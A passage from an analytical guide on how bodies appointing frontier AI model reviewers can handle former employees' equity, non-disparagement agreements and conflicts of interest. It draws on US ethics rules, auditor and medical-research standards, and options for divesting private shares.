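The whistleblowers' lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. This federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

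California has tighter limits on exit agreements. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code bars employers from using these agreements to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline could satisfy that minimum. The state also bars employers from demanding a release in return for wages they already owe, but courts have not treated every kind of equity as wages. A departing employee who refuses to sign may therefore have a good case for keeping vested equity, but can't be sure of winning.

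Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so outside reviewers are excluded. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An ordinary finding that a test was inadequate may not qualify.

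A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report AI safety dangers or security failures to the authorities or inside the company. Employers could not make them sign those rights away. Senator Grassley, a Republican who had asked OpenAI for its revised agreements (Grassley, 2024), introduced the bill in May 2025. It appears not to have passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

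For staff in London, British law voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger, so the law is broader in that respect than a rule that covers only illegal conduct. But workers must meet much stricter conditions to take such a warning to the press than to their employer or a regulator.

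Delaware law is more favorable to companies. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court allowed a financial firm to withhold deferred payments from former partners who had gone to competitors. It reasoned that the partners had been free to compete and had only given up a benefit by doing so. It concluded that courts should normally enforce such a contract without asking whether its terms are reasonable. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it applied the same principle to stock awards outside partnerships. LKQ, a car parts company, wanted a former plant manager to repay the proceeds of shares he had already sold. A reviewer who has sold all their shares may therefore still face a claim for the proceeds.

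Both cases concerned people who joined competitors, and neither settled whether a company can take equity from someone for an honest safety report. A company could argue that the former employee was likewise free to criticize it and chose to give up the equity. The reviewer could reply that the public has a stronger interest in safety warnings than in one more competitor. Delaware courts can also still refuse to enforce a contract in cases such as bad faith. Many AI companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, but their contracts with staff may choose another state's law. People who live and work in California can often reject a choice of Delaware law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. Because these questions are unsettled, a written release is far safer than a lawyer's opinion that the company would probably lose in court.

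### Clauses to look for

Companies use different names for these terms, and the most important one may be in a document that the candidate signed years before leaving.

| Clause | Where to look | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to sign a release on leaving | Joining papers, equity plan | Cancel vested equity if the holder refuses |
| Forfeiture for "cause" or "harmful conduct" | Grant notice, equity plan | Cancel equity after accusing the holder of misconduct |
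| Right to buy shares back | Equity plan, shareholder agreement | Force a sale, perhaps at the appraised price |
| Control over sales | Company bylaws, tender offer papers | Exclude the holder or set a lower limit |
| Return of sale proceeds | Grant notice, severance agreement | Demand money from shares already sold |
| Non-disparagement or non-interference | Joining papers, exit agreement | Sue over a critical report |
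| Secrecy of the agreement | Exit or severance agreement | Sue a holder who admits that it exists |

A right to cancel equity is most dangerous when the company also decides whether the holder has broken the rules. Under OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, people could take part in tender offers only if they complied with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI". The body should check whether the company can make this decision after the holder has left, and whether the holder can challenge it before a court or an independent arbitrator.

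Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over buying back their equity. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back equity that had already vested was "egregious and unusual". An ordinary buyback right doesn't have to rule out a candidate if the price is fair and the company cannot use the buyback to punish criticism.

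### Questions to ask when the agreement is secret

A candidate with a secret non-disparagement agreement cannot say whether they signed one without breaking the agreement or lying. Some internet companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for user data, and remove it if they receive one. The Canaries post adapted this practice by inviting former OpenAI staff who were free to criticize the company to say so publicly, which made the silence of the others more noticeable.

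An appointing body can do this in private. It should ask every candidate to confirm as many of these statements as they can, and to leave the others blank without giving a reason:

1. I am free to criticize this company, in public and in private, as long as I do not reveal its confidential information.
2. I am free to disclose every agreement I have with the company.
3. The company cannot cancel my equity, force me to sell it or stop me from selling it because of what I say.
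4. I would not have to repay any money if I criticized the company.
5. I have no pending dispute or negotiation with the company over my equity or my departure.

A blank does not prove that a clause exists. The candidate may have forgotten what they signed eight years ago, or may be unsure what it means. One former OpenAI employee kept quiet even after the company released them from the non-disparagement clause, because the release email did not give them permission to reveal that the clause existed. They asked human resources, which agreed to let them talk about it. One commenter on the post warned that a private contract could in theory require people to deny that it exists. A company would have trouble winning a lawsuit against someone for refusing to lie, but the possibility is another reason not to rely on the candidate's answers alone.

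The body should therefore ask the company as well. It can request a list of all the company's agreements with the candidate and written permission for the candidate to share them with it. If the body makes the same request for every candidate who has worked there, the company does not learn from it that a particular candidate left an answer blank. The candidate should not hand over a secret agreement until the permission arrives, and may need to consult a lawyer first.

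### The release letter

Before appointing a former employee who still has equity or a restrictive agreement, the body should get a letter signed by both the reviewer and a company officer with authority to change the contracts. In June 2024 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence, that contains a useful starting point. They asked companies not to ban criticism about risks, and not to punish it by interfering with "any vested economic benefit". That phrase covers a ban on selling as well as outright cancellation. A release for a reviewer needs to be more detailed:

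1. It should end every non-disparagement, non-interference and secrecy clause that could restrict the review, including mutual clauses. A statement that the company does not intend to enforce them is not enough.
2. It should cover the report, any later publication about it, and testimony to courts, regulators or lawmakers.
3. It should list the reviewer's shares, options and other awards, along with anything that later replaces them. The company should promise not to cancel them, force a sale or demand money from past sales because of the review.
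4. It should give the reviewer the same price, limit, timing and priority in tender offers as other former staff.
5. It should let the reviewer tell the body in confidence about relevant things they saw while working at the company. Otherwise an ordinary confidentiality agreement could still keep back the most useful evidence.
6. It should bind any parent company, any separate company that manages the equity, and any future owner.
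7. It should override the employee handbook, the equity plan and all earlier agreements, and the company should have no right to withdraw it. Warren and Trahan had to ask OpenAI which document would apply if its handbook and its employment agreements conflicted.
8. It should allow the reviewer and the body to publish the fact that the restrictions existed and that the company has lifted them.

The company may fear that the letter will protect a reviewer who commits fraud or leaks its source code. It can keep its ordinary remedies for both, as long as an independent arbitrator decides whether the reviewer did either before anyone cancels or otherwise interferes with the equity.

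The body can include a standard release in the agreement that gives it access to the model, so that the company signs before it knows who the reviewers will be. If the body instead waits until a draft report exists, the company can bargain over the findings in return for its signature. If the body asks for a release separately for each candidate, the company can block the people it expects to be critical by refusing to sign.

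If the company still refuses, the body should not appoint anyone whose equity the company can cancel or lock up over a critical report. The decision is harder when a candidate has no equity and has signed only a non-disparagement clause. A government body may have legal powers that protect the reviewer's report, and it could promise to pay the reviewer's legal costs if the company sues. A small non-profit usually has neither the powers nor the money, so it should choose someone else.

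## Deciding whether the holding disqualifies the reviewer

A signed release stops the company from punishing a reviewer, but the reviewer still owns shares that may lose value because of the review. The appointing body must decide whether ownership alone rules the person out. It can borrow tests from government ethics, medical research and financial auditing, which set very different limits for shares in listed companies. For private shares, these fields mostly set no minimum, so even a single share counts, although in some fields it only leads to further checks.

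The example reviewer left a private AI company 18 months ago with 20,000 shares and 5,000 vested options, worth $4.45 million at the last tender price. A US agency now wants the reviewer's advice on whether the company's next model is safe to release.

### The US criminal statute

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal officials to work on certain matters in which they have a financial interest. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official broke the law willfully. The statute covers special government employees, so it applies to most outside experts whom a US agency appoints. It does not apply to METR's staff or to a company's own review board, but they can use the same test.

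The rule applies only if the official takes part in the matter "personally and substantially". The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) counts recommendations, advice and investigations as well as decisions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), the official's part must be significant but need not determine the outcome. So the example reviewer would meet this condition even as one of twenty advisers. By contrast, the regulation allows a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation to tell the investigators whether they can hire more staff, because that question is peripheral. Likewise, a shareholder could arrange building passes for a team of model testers, but could not help them decide whether a test was adequate.

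The work must also concern a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A review of one company's model qualifies. A regulation that applies only to frontier developers probably does too, because the Code of Federal Regulations lists a regulation for meat-packing plants as an example of a particular matter. A safety rule for every employer in the country does not qualify. The example reviewer could advise on how all American businesses should use AI, but probably not on testing requirements for frontier developers.

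The hardest condition to apply is that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's finances. This requires a close causal link, not a chain of speculative events, and a real possibility of gain or loss of any amount. The review clearly meets this condition if the agency can block the release. If the agency only sends the company a confidential report, the reviewer could argue that a loss is too speculative because it depends on how the company responds and whether investors find out.

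I would be a brave reviewer who relied on that argument.

The regulation gives the example of an adviser whose university is helping to develop a dialysis device. A government committee's questions about the device would require the university to do more tests, which is enough to give the university a direct financial interest. A model review that forces the developer to repeat its tests would probably also affect the developer directly.

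Finally, the official must know about the interest. The example reviewer almost certainly does, having answered the appointing body's questions about their holdings. Shares in a parent company normally count as an interest too, because OGE generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as one that affects its parent. An official with Alphabet shares would have an interest in a review of Google DeepMind, as would one with SpaceX shares in a review of xAI.

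The regulation treats a fixed pension differently from equity. In its example, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency will receive $500 a month from his former employer, a waste company, starting at age 62. He may inspect the company without breaking section 208 because his findings are unlikely to affect its ability to pay him. But he must still consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality. The separate impartiality rule covers a former employer for one year after an official leaves, so the example reviewer is already past the standard period.

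Section 208 also counts the financial interests of any organization with which the official is negotiating for a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes an assessment of Anthropic that METR published shortly before the company's listing, because one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. A US official in that position would have had to stay out of the assessment or get a waiver.

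### Why private shares get no small-holding exemption

Officials can ignore some small holdings. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the main limit from $5,000 to $15,000, where it appears to have stayed. An official may work on a matter if the official, their spouse and their minor children together own no more than $15,000 of stock in the companies that are parties to it. The limit is $25,000 for companies that are affected but aren't parties, such as a rival of the company under review. For rules that cover a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all of them.

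These limits apply only to publicly traded securities, which the regulation defines, for company stock, as those registered with the SEC and listed on an exchange. Private shares get no exemption, so one share worth $180 disqualifies an official just as 20,000 shares do. A former Anthropic employee has been able to use the exemption for ordinary shares since the company listed in November, but a former OpenAI employee cannot.

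Even if the company were listed, the example reviewer could keep only 83 of the 20,000 shares at $180 a share. A reviewer who sold every share but kept a few options would still have a disqualifying interest, because the regulation's definition of a security includes common stock, preferred stock and bonds but does not mention stock options.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* has a separate, more generous exemption for mutual funds. An official can own any amount of a diversified fund, including an ordinary index fund that contains Alphabet and Amazon. A fund that concentrates on one industry has a $50,000 limit, which would apply to a fund of AI companies.

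Any limit based on value also reduces privacy. When the government proposed the $15,000 limit, one commenter objected that officials would list fewer assets but have to reveal more about each one's value, according to the Federal Register (2002). With private shares, the official and the agency would also have to agree on their value.

### The Gelsinger case and medical research

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. James Wilson directed the institute behind the trial. He had also founded Genovo, a private company, and held up to 30% of its stock. Genovo funded part of the institute's research and had rights to develop the institute's discoveries. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson reportedly received stock worth $13.5 million.

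The Food and Drug Administration found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. Nobody has shown that Wilson's stake caused these failures. The university knew about the stake and had kept him away from recruiting and treating patients. But after Gelsinger died, outsiders could not tell whether the team had carried on because the evidence supported it or because stopping would have hurt Genovo.

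A ban on equity would have removed that second explanation without anyone having to establish what Wilson was thinking. In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy decided that anyone who selects patients, obtains their consent or manages their treatment should own no equity in the company sponsoring the trial. The closest equivalents in an AI review are the people who choose the tests and decide whether the results are good enough.

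US government rules on research are broader but less strict. The Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, used to let researchers ignore equity worth up to $10,000, as long as it was no more than 5% of the company. The current rule, 42 CFR 50.603, counts any equity in a private company, explicitly including stock options, as a "significant financial interest". For a listed company, the threshold is $5,000 for equity and the past year's payments from the company combined. Universities apply such rules through their own policies. MIT (2017), for example, adds together a researcher's pay, sponsored travel and equity from the same company.

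An interest can be "significant" here without disqualifying the researcher. The researcher must report it to their university, which decides whether it could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, the university must manage the conflict, perhaps by having someone else analyze the data or by requiring the researcher to sell the holding. The example reviewer would have to report everything but might still be able to take part.

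The FDA has a similar rule for people who test new drugs and devices. 21 CFR 54.2 covers any ownership interest or stock option whose value can't be readily determined from public prices, as well as holdings of listed shares above $50,000 during the study and for a year afterwards. The company that submits the study must disclose these interests. The FDA can then audit the data, ask for another study or refuse to rely on the results. An AI review body could similarly have a second team repeat the most important tests, although it may not have time to do so before a release.

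Ethics boards that approve research on people have a simpler rule. Under 45 CFR 46.107, a member with a conflicting interest may not take part in reviewing a project, except to provide information the board requests. Under this rule, the example reviewer could explain how the company normally stores its test results if the board asked, but could not join the discussion of whether the results were reassuring.

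The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are more permissive when they write treatment guidelines. Under their rules, as Bak-Coleman describes them, a panelist with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Ties to a company with a competing product also count. This lets the panel use more of the expert's knowledge, but a respected specialist can sway colleagues without voting.

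### Financial auditors and the newer AI laws

Auditors face the strictest ban. Under SEC Rule 2-01, an accounting firm is not independent if certain people have a direct investment of any size in a company it audits, including stocks, bonds and options. The rule covers the audit team, its supervisors, partners in the lead partner's office and the immediate families of all three groups. Even an auditor who inherits shares must dispose of them within 30 days of knowing about them and being able to do so.

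The rule also bars former employees of the audited company from auditing any period when they worked there. If a review body copied this rule, the example reviewer would have to dispose of the whole holding before starting, and still could not judge safety tests that the company ran before the reviewer left. The restriction on former employees is worth copying, since people are poor judges of work they helped to produce.

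A ban on shares does not remove other financial ties. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. An AI evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its contracts could have the same problem even if none of its staff own shares.

The European Union's AI Act is less precise, giving no figure for shareholdings. It sets up a scientific panel of experts who advise on general-purpose models and can alert the authorities to serious risks. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of their interests. Someone with $4.45 million of a developer's equity would be hard to call independent of it, but the answer is less clear for a panelist with a few hundred dollars of listed stock.

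Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Former employees who hope to work on the first audits have about a year to deal with their equity.

### The AI field's own standards

The clearest statement from a developer is in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), where the company wrote that evaluators need independence and "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Anthropic gave no minimum amount, so its criterion is closer to the auditors' rule than to section 208. In the same update, it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators.

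These evaluators are organizations, so Accenture, for example, could own no Anthropic stock while an Accenture employee on the project owned a great deal. A body that adopts the criterion should state that it covers each person who works on the review, their spouse or partner, and their dependent children.

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and to disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses free access to the companies' models. These limits apply to METR's funding and do not show what its individual reviewers own. A body that relies on METR's work should ask about the holdings of the reviewers assigned to it. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes the conflict policy of Apollo Research,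 another evaluator.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a broader case for independence in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argued that the public cannot check most claims about frontier systems directly, because the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so people need a reason to trust the auditors they rely on. They called for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

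A cooling-off period does little to reduce a conflict of interest from equity unless the person also sells the shares. The example reviewer left the company 18 months ago, which may have weakened old loyalties, but the shares are worth as much to the reviewer as they would be to someone who left last week.

| Standard | Listed shares that count | Private shares that count | Effect on the example reviewer |
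|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Over $15,000 in the parties | Any | Must stay out unless the agency grants a waiver |
| Public Health Service | Over $5,000, including recent payments | Any | Must report the equity; the university decides what to do |
| FDA | Over $50,000 | Any | Sponsor must disclose it; the FDA may question the data |
| Research ethics boards | No figure | No figure | May only supply information |
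| SEC auditor rule | Any | Any | Cannot take part in the audit |
| Anthropic's criterion | Any | Any | Cannot evaluate the company |

The limits for listed shares vary widely, but every standard in the table that gives a figure counts private holdings of any size. One reason is that it is hard to check whether a private holding is below a threshold. Another is that private companies are often small, so one trial or product can decide what their shares are worth. The second reason is weaker for a developer as large as OpenAI, where a single review is unlikely to determine whether the company succeeds or fails. However, its former staff still cannot sell their shares freely.

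### Whether a stake changes what the reviewer believes

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest still judge accurately in private. If a conflicted reviewer does, and only softens the report, the body could ask for the reviewer's candid opinion in confidence or promise to reward accuracy.

Researchers gave participants information about a company that was for sale and asked them to estimate its value. Some acted as auditors for the buyer and others as auditors for the seller. Each participant gave a public valuation and a private one, with a clear incentive to make the private one accurate. Those on the seller's side tended to give higher values than those on the buyer's side in both valuations. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

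This makes a reviewer's sincerity much less reassuring. The Anthropic employee who joined the discussion of Carlsmith's move may be right that his shares had no effect on him, but he could say so just as honestly if his judgment had shifted in the way the experiments suggest.

The experiments are limited evidence about AI reviewers. The participants played a role for a short time and did not own shares in a former employer. They also had to value a company, which leaves a lot of room for opinion. Whether a model can break into a particular test network is a much clearer question, so bias would be unlikely to change a reviewer's answer. Bias is more likely to affect decisions such as which tests to run, when to stop looking for a dangerous ability, and whether a worrying result was a fluke.

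The results are also a reason not to rely on the sale of shares alone. Acting for one side was enough to influence people's estimates, so the body should pair even a former employee who has sold every share with someone who has never worked at the company.

### A flat ban or a threshold

A flat ban is easy to apply because the body does not have to value the equity or decide which of its three prices to use. Candidates know in advance whether their equity disqualifies them, and the public can understand the rule.

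The case for a threshold is that very small holdings hardly matter. A reviewer with 80 shares at $180 would lose $720 if the price fell by 5%. If a harsh finding raised the chance of that fall by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $72, which seems too little to justify excluding a good expert.

But few former employees own so little, because even a small fraction of the average Anthropic employee's holding would be far above $15,000. A low threshold would therefore readmit hardly any of the specialists a review body most wants. A $1 million threshold would readmit more, but some would then be reviewing a company in which they had most of their savings.

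The body could instead compare the holding with the reviewer's total wealth. This better measures how much a loss would hurt, but it would let a rich founder with $2 million of the company's stock review it while excluding a young engineer with $100,000. The founder probably has closer ties to the company, and outsiders would find the result hard to accept. The body could also set a limit on the expected loss, but it would have to guess how a finding might affect the release and the share price, and a candidate could easily guess differently and reach the opposite answer.

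Thresholds make most sense for an organization the size of the US government, which would otherwise have to check trivial holdings for a huge number of officials and decisions. A panel of a dozen reviewers can instead ask them to sell any listed shares in the company under review. Someone with $10,000 of Alphabet stock can usually do that in minutes.

A ban mainly hurts people who cannot sell their shares, since it excludes them for a holding they may be eager to give up. It can also let a private developer keep out likely critics by refusing to let them sell. Large accounting firms can accept a flat ban because they have many accountants with no shares in a given client, but far fewer people know how a particular AI developer trains and tests its models.

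The ethics-board rule lets the panel use some of this knowledge, because a former employee with equity can answer its questions without judging the model. But the panel has to know what to ask. The former employee might know that the company keeps failed test runs in a separate database, but a panel that has never heard of the database won't ask about it. The panel should therefore interview the person before the review begins and ask which records and tests to request. The person then leaves, without seeing the results or commenting on a draft. A US agency would need to consult its ethics officials before trying this, because giving advice counts as participation under section 208.

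Panels can also combine people with different gaps in their knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditing organizations that lack some necessary expertise should use subcontractors or form consortia. An academic who understands the tests and a former employee of another developer who no longer holds equity may together replace much of what one conflicted insider could offer.

An AI review body may occasionally be unable to replace a reviewer who holds equity. The Association of American Medical Colleges faced a similar problem in 2001, since the inventor of a new surgical device may be the only person who can safely use it. It recommended a presumption that people with a significant financial interest should not conduct research on human subjects unless they could show compelling circumstances. An AI review body can likewise bar equity holders from choosing the tests, judging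 the results or signing the report, and grant a written waiver in the rare case where it cannot replace someone.

### The decision table

The table applies that approach to the most common holdings. It uses the US limit of $25,000 for listed shares in rivals, because a rival's gain from a harsh review is less certain than the reviewed company's loss. The middle column covers anyone who chooses tests, judges results or writes any part of the findings. In every row, the company must also have given up any power to cancel the equity or silence the reviewer.

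| What the reviewer has | Can they judge the model? | Can they only supply information? |
|---|---|---|
| Private shares, options or stock units in the company, in any amount | No, until the interest ends | Yes, if the body discloses the holding |
| Options or stock units in the company after it lists | No, until the interest ends | Yes, if the body discloses the holding |
| Listed shares in the company or its parent | No, until they sell; a US agency may allow up to $15,000 | Yes, if the body discloses the holding |
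| Private equity in a direct rival | No, until the interest ends | Yes, if the body discloses the holding |
| Listed shares in a direct rival or a major investor in the company | Yes, up to $25,000; above that, they should sell down first | Yes, if the body discloses the holding |
| A diversified fund that includes any of these companies | Yes | Yes |
| A job offer from the company, or talks about one | No, until they decline the offer or the talks end | Yes, if the body discloses the talks |
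| No equity left, but past employment at the company | Yes, except for work done while they were there | Yes |

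## Selling or giving up shares that have no open market

Someone who holds equity in a private company cannot judge its models until they have disposed of that equity, which usually requires both a buyer and the company's permission. So a candidate who agrees at the interview to sell may still be a shareholder a year later.

### Why the company has to agree

Private companies restrict sales of their shares through their bylaws and equity plans. In a public notice, OpenAI (2025) warned that nobody may transfer its equity, or pledge it as security for a loan, without its written consent. It added that an unapproved deal might invalidate the equity. A reviewer who sold without consent to remove a conflict could therefore lose the shares and face a claim from the buyer. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule that made any sale void without board approval.

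Most startups require board approval for sales of common stock, the kind staff own, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Many also have a right of first refusal. If the example reviewer finds a buyer at $180 a share, the company has a set period, often 30 days, to buy the shares on the same terms. The reviewer gets the money either way, so this right alone does not keep anyone in a conflict. But it deters buyers, who may spend weeks studying a company and then lose the shares to it.

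Under Delaware law, a new transfer restriction does not bind existing shares unless their holder agreed to it or voted for it. An early employee might therefore own shares that newer restrictions don't cover. But the original grant papers often commit the holder to future bylaws, and few buyers will pay full price for shares that could involve them in a lawsuit.

Some holders try to get around the rules with a forward contract, in which they take the buyer's money now and promise to deliver the shares once the company allows it. A reviewer who did this would no longer gain or lose from the share price, but they would still legally own the shares and need the company's consent to deliver them, and they might have to repay the buyer if the company refused. OpenAI treats forwards as a breach of its restrictions, and Anthropic warned buyers that these contracts might be worthless. Axios thought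 companies would find these private agreements nearly impossible to police, so an appointing body should ask reviewers about them directly.

Hedging the shares with an investment that gains when they fall is no better. A reviewer who used to work at OpenAI could bet against Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, but most of Microsoft's value comes from other businesses. The bet would protect the reviewer poorly and give them a financial interest in Microsoft as well. Many equity plans also ban hedging.

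### Options and the tax on exercising them

People who have only 90 days to exercise their options after leaving a company can either let the options lapse and get nothing for them, or pay for shares they cannot sell. Many former employees have a conflict of interest because they bought the shares.

The example reviewer has more time, but the bill is still large. Exercising the remaining 5,000 options costs $50,000 at the $10 strike price. For ordinary options, US tax law also treats the gap between the strike price and the share's fair market value as pay. A private company normally takes that value from its 409A appraisal, which is $120 here, so the reviewer has $550,000 of taxable income. At an assumed combined federal and state rate of 45%, the tax is $247,500. The reviewer must pay almost $300,000 in cash and receives only shares in return. If the price falls to $60 before the next chance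 to sell, the shares will be worth about what the reviewer paid for them, including tax.

Exercising incentive stock options creates no ordinary income tax, but it can trigger the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation that makes some people with low normal tax bills owe more. Former employees lose this treatment if they exercise more than three months after leaving, so it would not apply to someone who left 18 months ago and exercises now.

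Some tender offers let people exercise options and sell the shares in one step, so they can pay the strike price and the tax from the proceeds. People whose restricted stock units are waiting for a listing have no shares to sell yet. They can only give the units up or ask the company to waive the listing condition.

### What recent tender offers allowed

OpenAI's last three reported tender offers came about ten months apart. Fortune reported that in December 2024 roughly 400 current and former staff could sell shares to SoftBank for $210 each. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of vested shares to outside investors, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Each person could sell up to $30 million, and about 75 people reached that limit. The others sold about $8.3 million each on average, according to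 36Kr's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). The article also reported that sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years.

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of its shares, again from both current and former staff. The deal valued the company at $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

Anthropic began a tender offer in February 2026 at a valuation of about $350 billion. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the offer was open to current and former employees and could reach $5 billion to $6 billion. According to Augment, it was completed in April. In late May investors put another $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies that the share price had more than doubled since February.

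Former staff could take part in all four offers, at least in principle. In 2024, OpenAI also promised them the same sales limit as current staff. The two-year rule could still exclude someone who exercised options recently, if the company counts from the date of exercise. An appointing body should ask for the offer document, which gives the rule in full.

The body should also check whether the limit is a sum of money or a percentage. Under OpenAI's $30 million limit, someone with $4.45 million of eligible equity could have sold all of it if investors wanted enough shares. A former OpenAI employee who still has a few million dollars of stock may therefore have turned down a chance to sell. The body should ask whether they did, because someone who chose to stay invested has a weaker claim to special help than someone who never had the chance to sell.

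### The example reviewer after a tender offer

The next tender offer at the example reviewer's company covers 40% of each holder's vested shares at $180 per share, so the reviewer sells 8,000 shares for $1.44 million before tax. If the shares cost $10 each for tax purposes and the reviewer has owned them for more than a year, federal tax at the top long-term rate of 23.8% comes to about $324,000. California would also tax the gain.

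The reviewer still has 12,000 shares worth $2.16 million and 5,000 options worth $850,000, a total of $3.01 million. A 5% fall in the share price would now cost the reviewer $153,000, compared with $225,000 before the sale. The reviewer can absorb that loss more easily with more than $1 million in the bank, but remains disqualified.

Waiting for more tender offers does not help much. If the reviewer sells 40% of their remaining shares in each offer, they will still have about 1,555 shares after five offers, worth $280,000 at today's price. At OpenAI's pace, the fifth offer would come more than three years after the first, while a review before a model's release may last only a few weeks.

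The conflict of interest is most awkward between accepting an offer for the shares and receiving the money. US rules keep a tender offer open for at least 20 business days, and the buyer can often withdraw if the company's prospects suddenly worsen. A reviewer awaiting payment therefore has a strong reason to hope that no alarming finding appears before the money arrives. The body should count shares as sold only once the reviewer has been paid.

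It should also keep confidential material from the reviewer until then. Selling after seeing unpublished test results could be insider trading, and the US law against it covers private shares too.

### The other ways out

A tender offer is open to many holders at once. The reviewer can also arrange an individual sale with the company or give the equity away.

| Exit | Cash for the example reviewer, before tax | What remains |
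|---|---|---|
| Tender offer for 40% of the shares | $1.44 million | $3.01 million of equity |
| Sale of everything to the company at the tender price | $4.45 million | Nothing, if the company pays in full at once |
| Gift of the shares to a charity | None | The 5,000 options, and a tie to the charity if the reviewer helps to run it |
| Gift of the shares to a donor-advised fund | None | The 5,000 options, and a wish for the fund to grow |
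| Forfeiture of everything | None | No financial interest |

A blind trust is missing from the table because the reviewer would still benefit from the shares inside it.

The company can buy back the shares and pay $170 for each option it cancels. Whether this ends the conflict depends on the terms. If the company pays in instalments, it owes the reviewer money throughout the review. Some buyback agreements also promise extra money if the company later lists at a higher price, so the reviewer would keep most of their original financial interest.

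When a company buys back a reviewer's shares, the price also needs to come from a formula, such as matching the price in the last tender offer. If the company can negotiate the price, it can pay more to a reviewer it expects to be friendly. Even at a fair price, a company that buys out only the candidates it likes is in effect choosing its own reviewers.

Charitable gifts need the company's consent too. Holders usually cannot transfer options to anyone, so the example reviewer would have to either exercise them and pay the tax before donating the shares, or give the options up separately. Some charities refuse private shares because they would have the same trouble selling them.

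The tax benefit is also smaller than donors may expect. Someone in the US who gives a public charity shares they have held for more than a year can usually deduct the shares' market value, but only up to 30% of their income in any one year. They can carry the rest forward for five more years. A reviewer with an income of $300,000 could therefore deduct about $540,000 over the six years. The 20,000 shares are worth $2.4 million even at the appraised price, so most of the deduction would expire unused.

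Once the gift is complete, the reviewer cannot profit from the shares. But under section 208, a gift to a foundation that the reviewer helps to run would not end the legal conflict. A gift to a 25-year-old daughter would, because she is no longer a minor. Few outsiders would be convinced that giving the shares to a daughter removes the conflict, and a review body should not accept it as a solution.

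If the shares are in a donor-advised fund, the body can ask the charity that runs the fund to sell them at the first opportunity, but the charity may have to wait for the same tender offers as other shareholders. Until the charity sells, the body should treat the reviewer as having a conflict, though a weaker one than an owner has.

Forfeiture is the quickest exit because it does not need a buyer. The reviewer signs the equity away, and the company confirms the cancellation in writing. The letter should also rule out any side promise to restore the equity. Otherwise, a reviewer could give up their shares, write a lenient report and receive a new grant a few months later.

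### The certificate of divestiture

Some US officials can postpone the tax on a sale that removes a conflict. Section 1043 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 1043) lets them apply for a certificate of divestiture, which the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) issues if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict-of-interest rules. Officials must get the certificate before selling. They have 60 days after the sale to put the proceeds into US government bonds or an approved diversified fund, and they owe tax immediately only on gains they don't reinvest. The rest of the tax is due when they sell the new investment.

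If the example reviewer joined the agency full time and managed to sell all 20,000 shares at $180, the gain would be $3.4 million, and the certificate could defer about $809,000 of federal tax. The certificate would not defer the income tax on exercising the options, because the law treats that income as pay.

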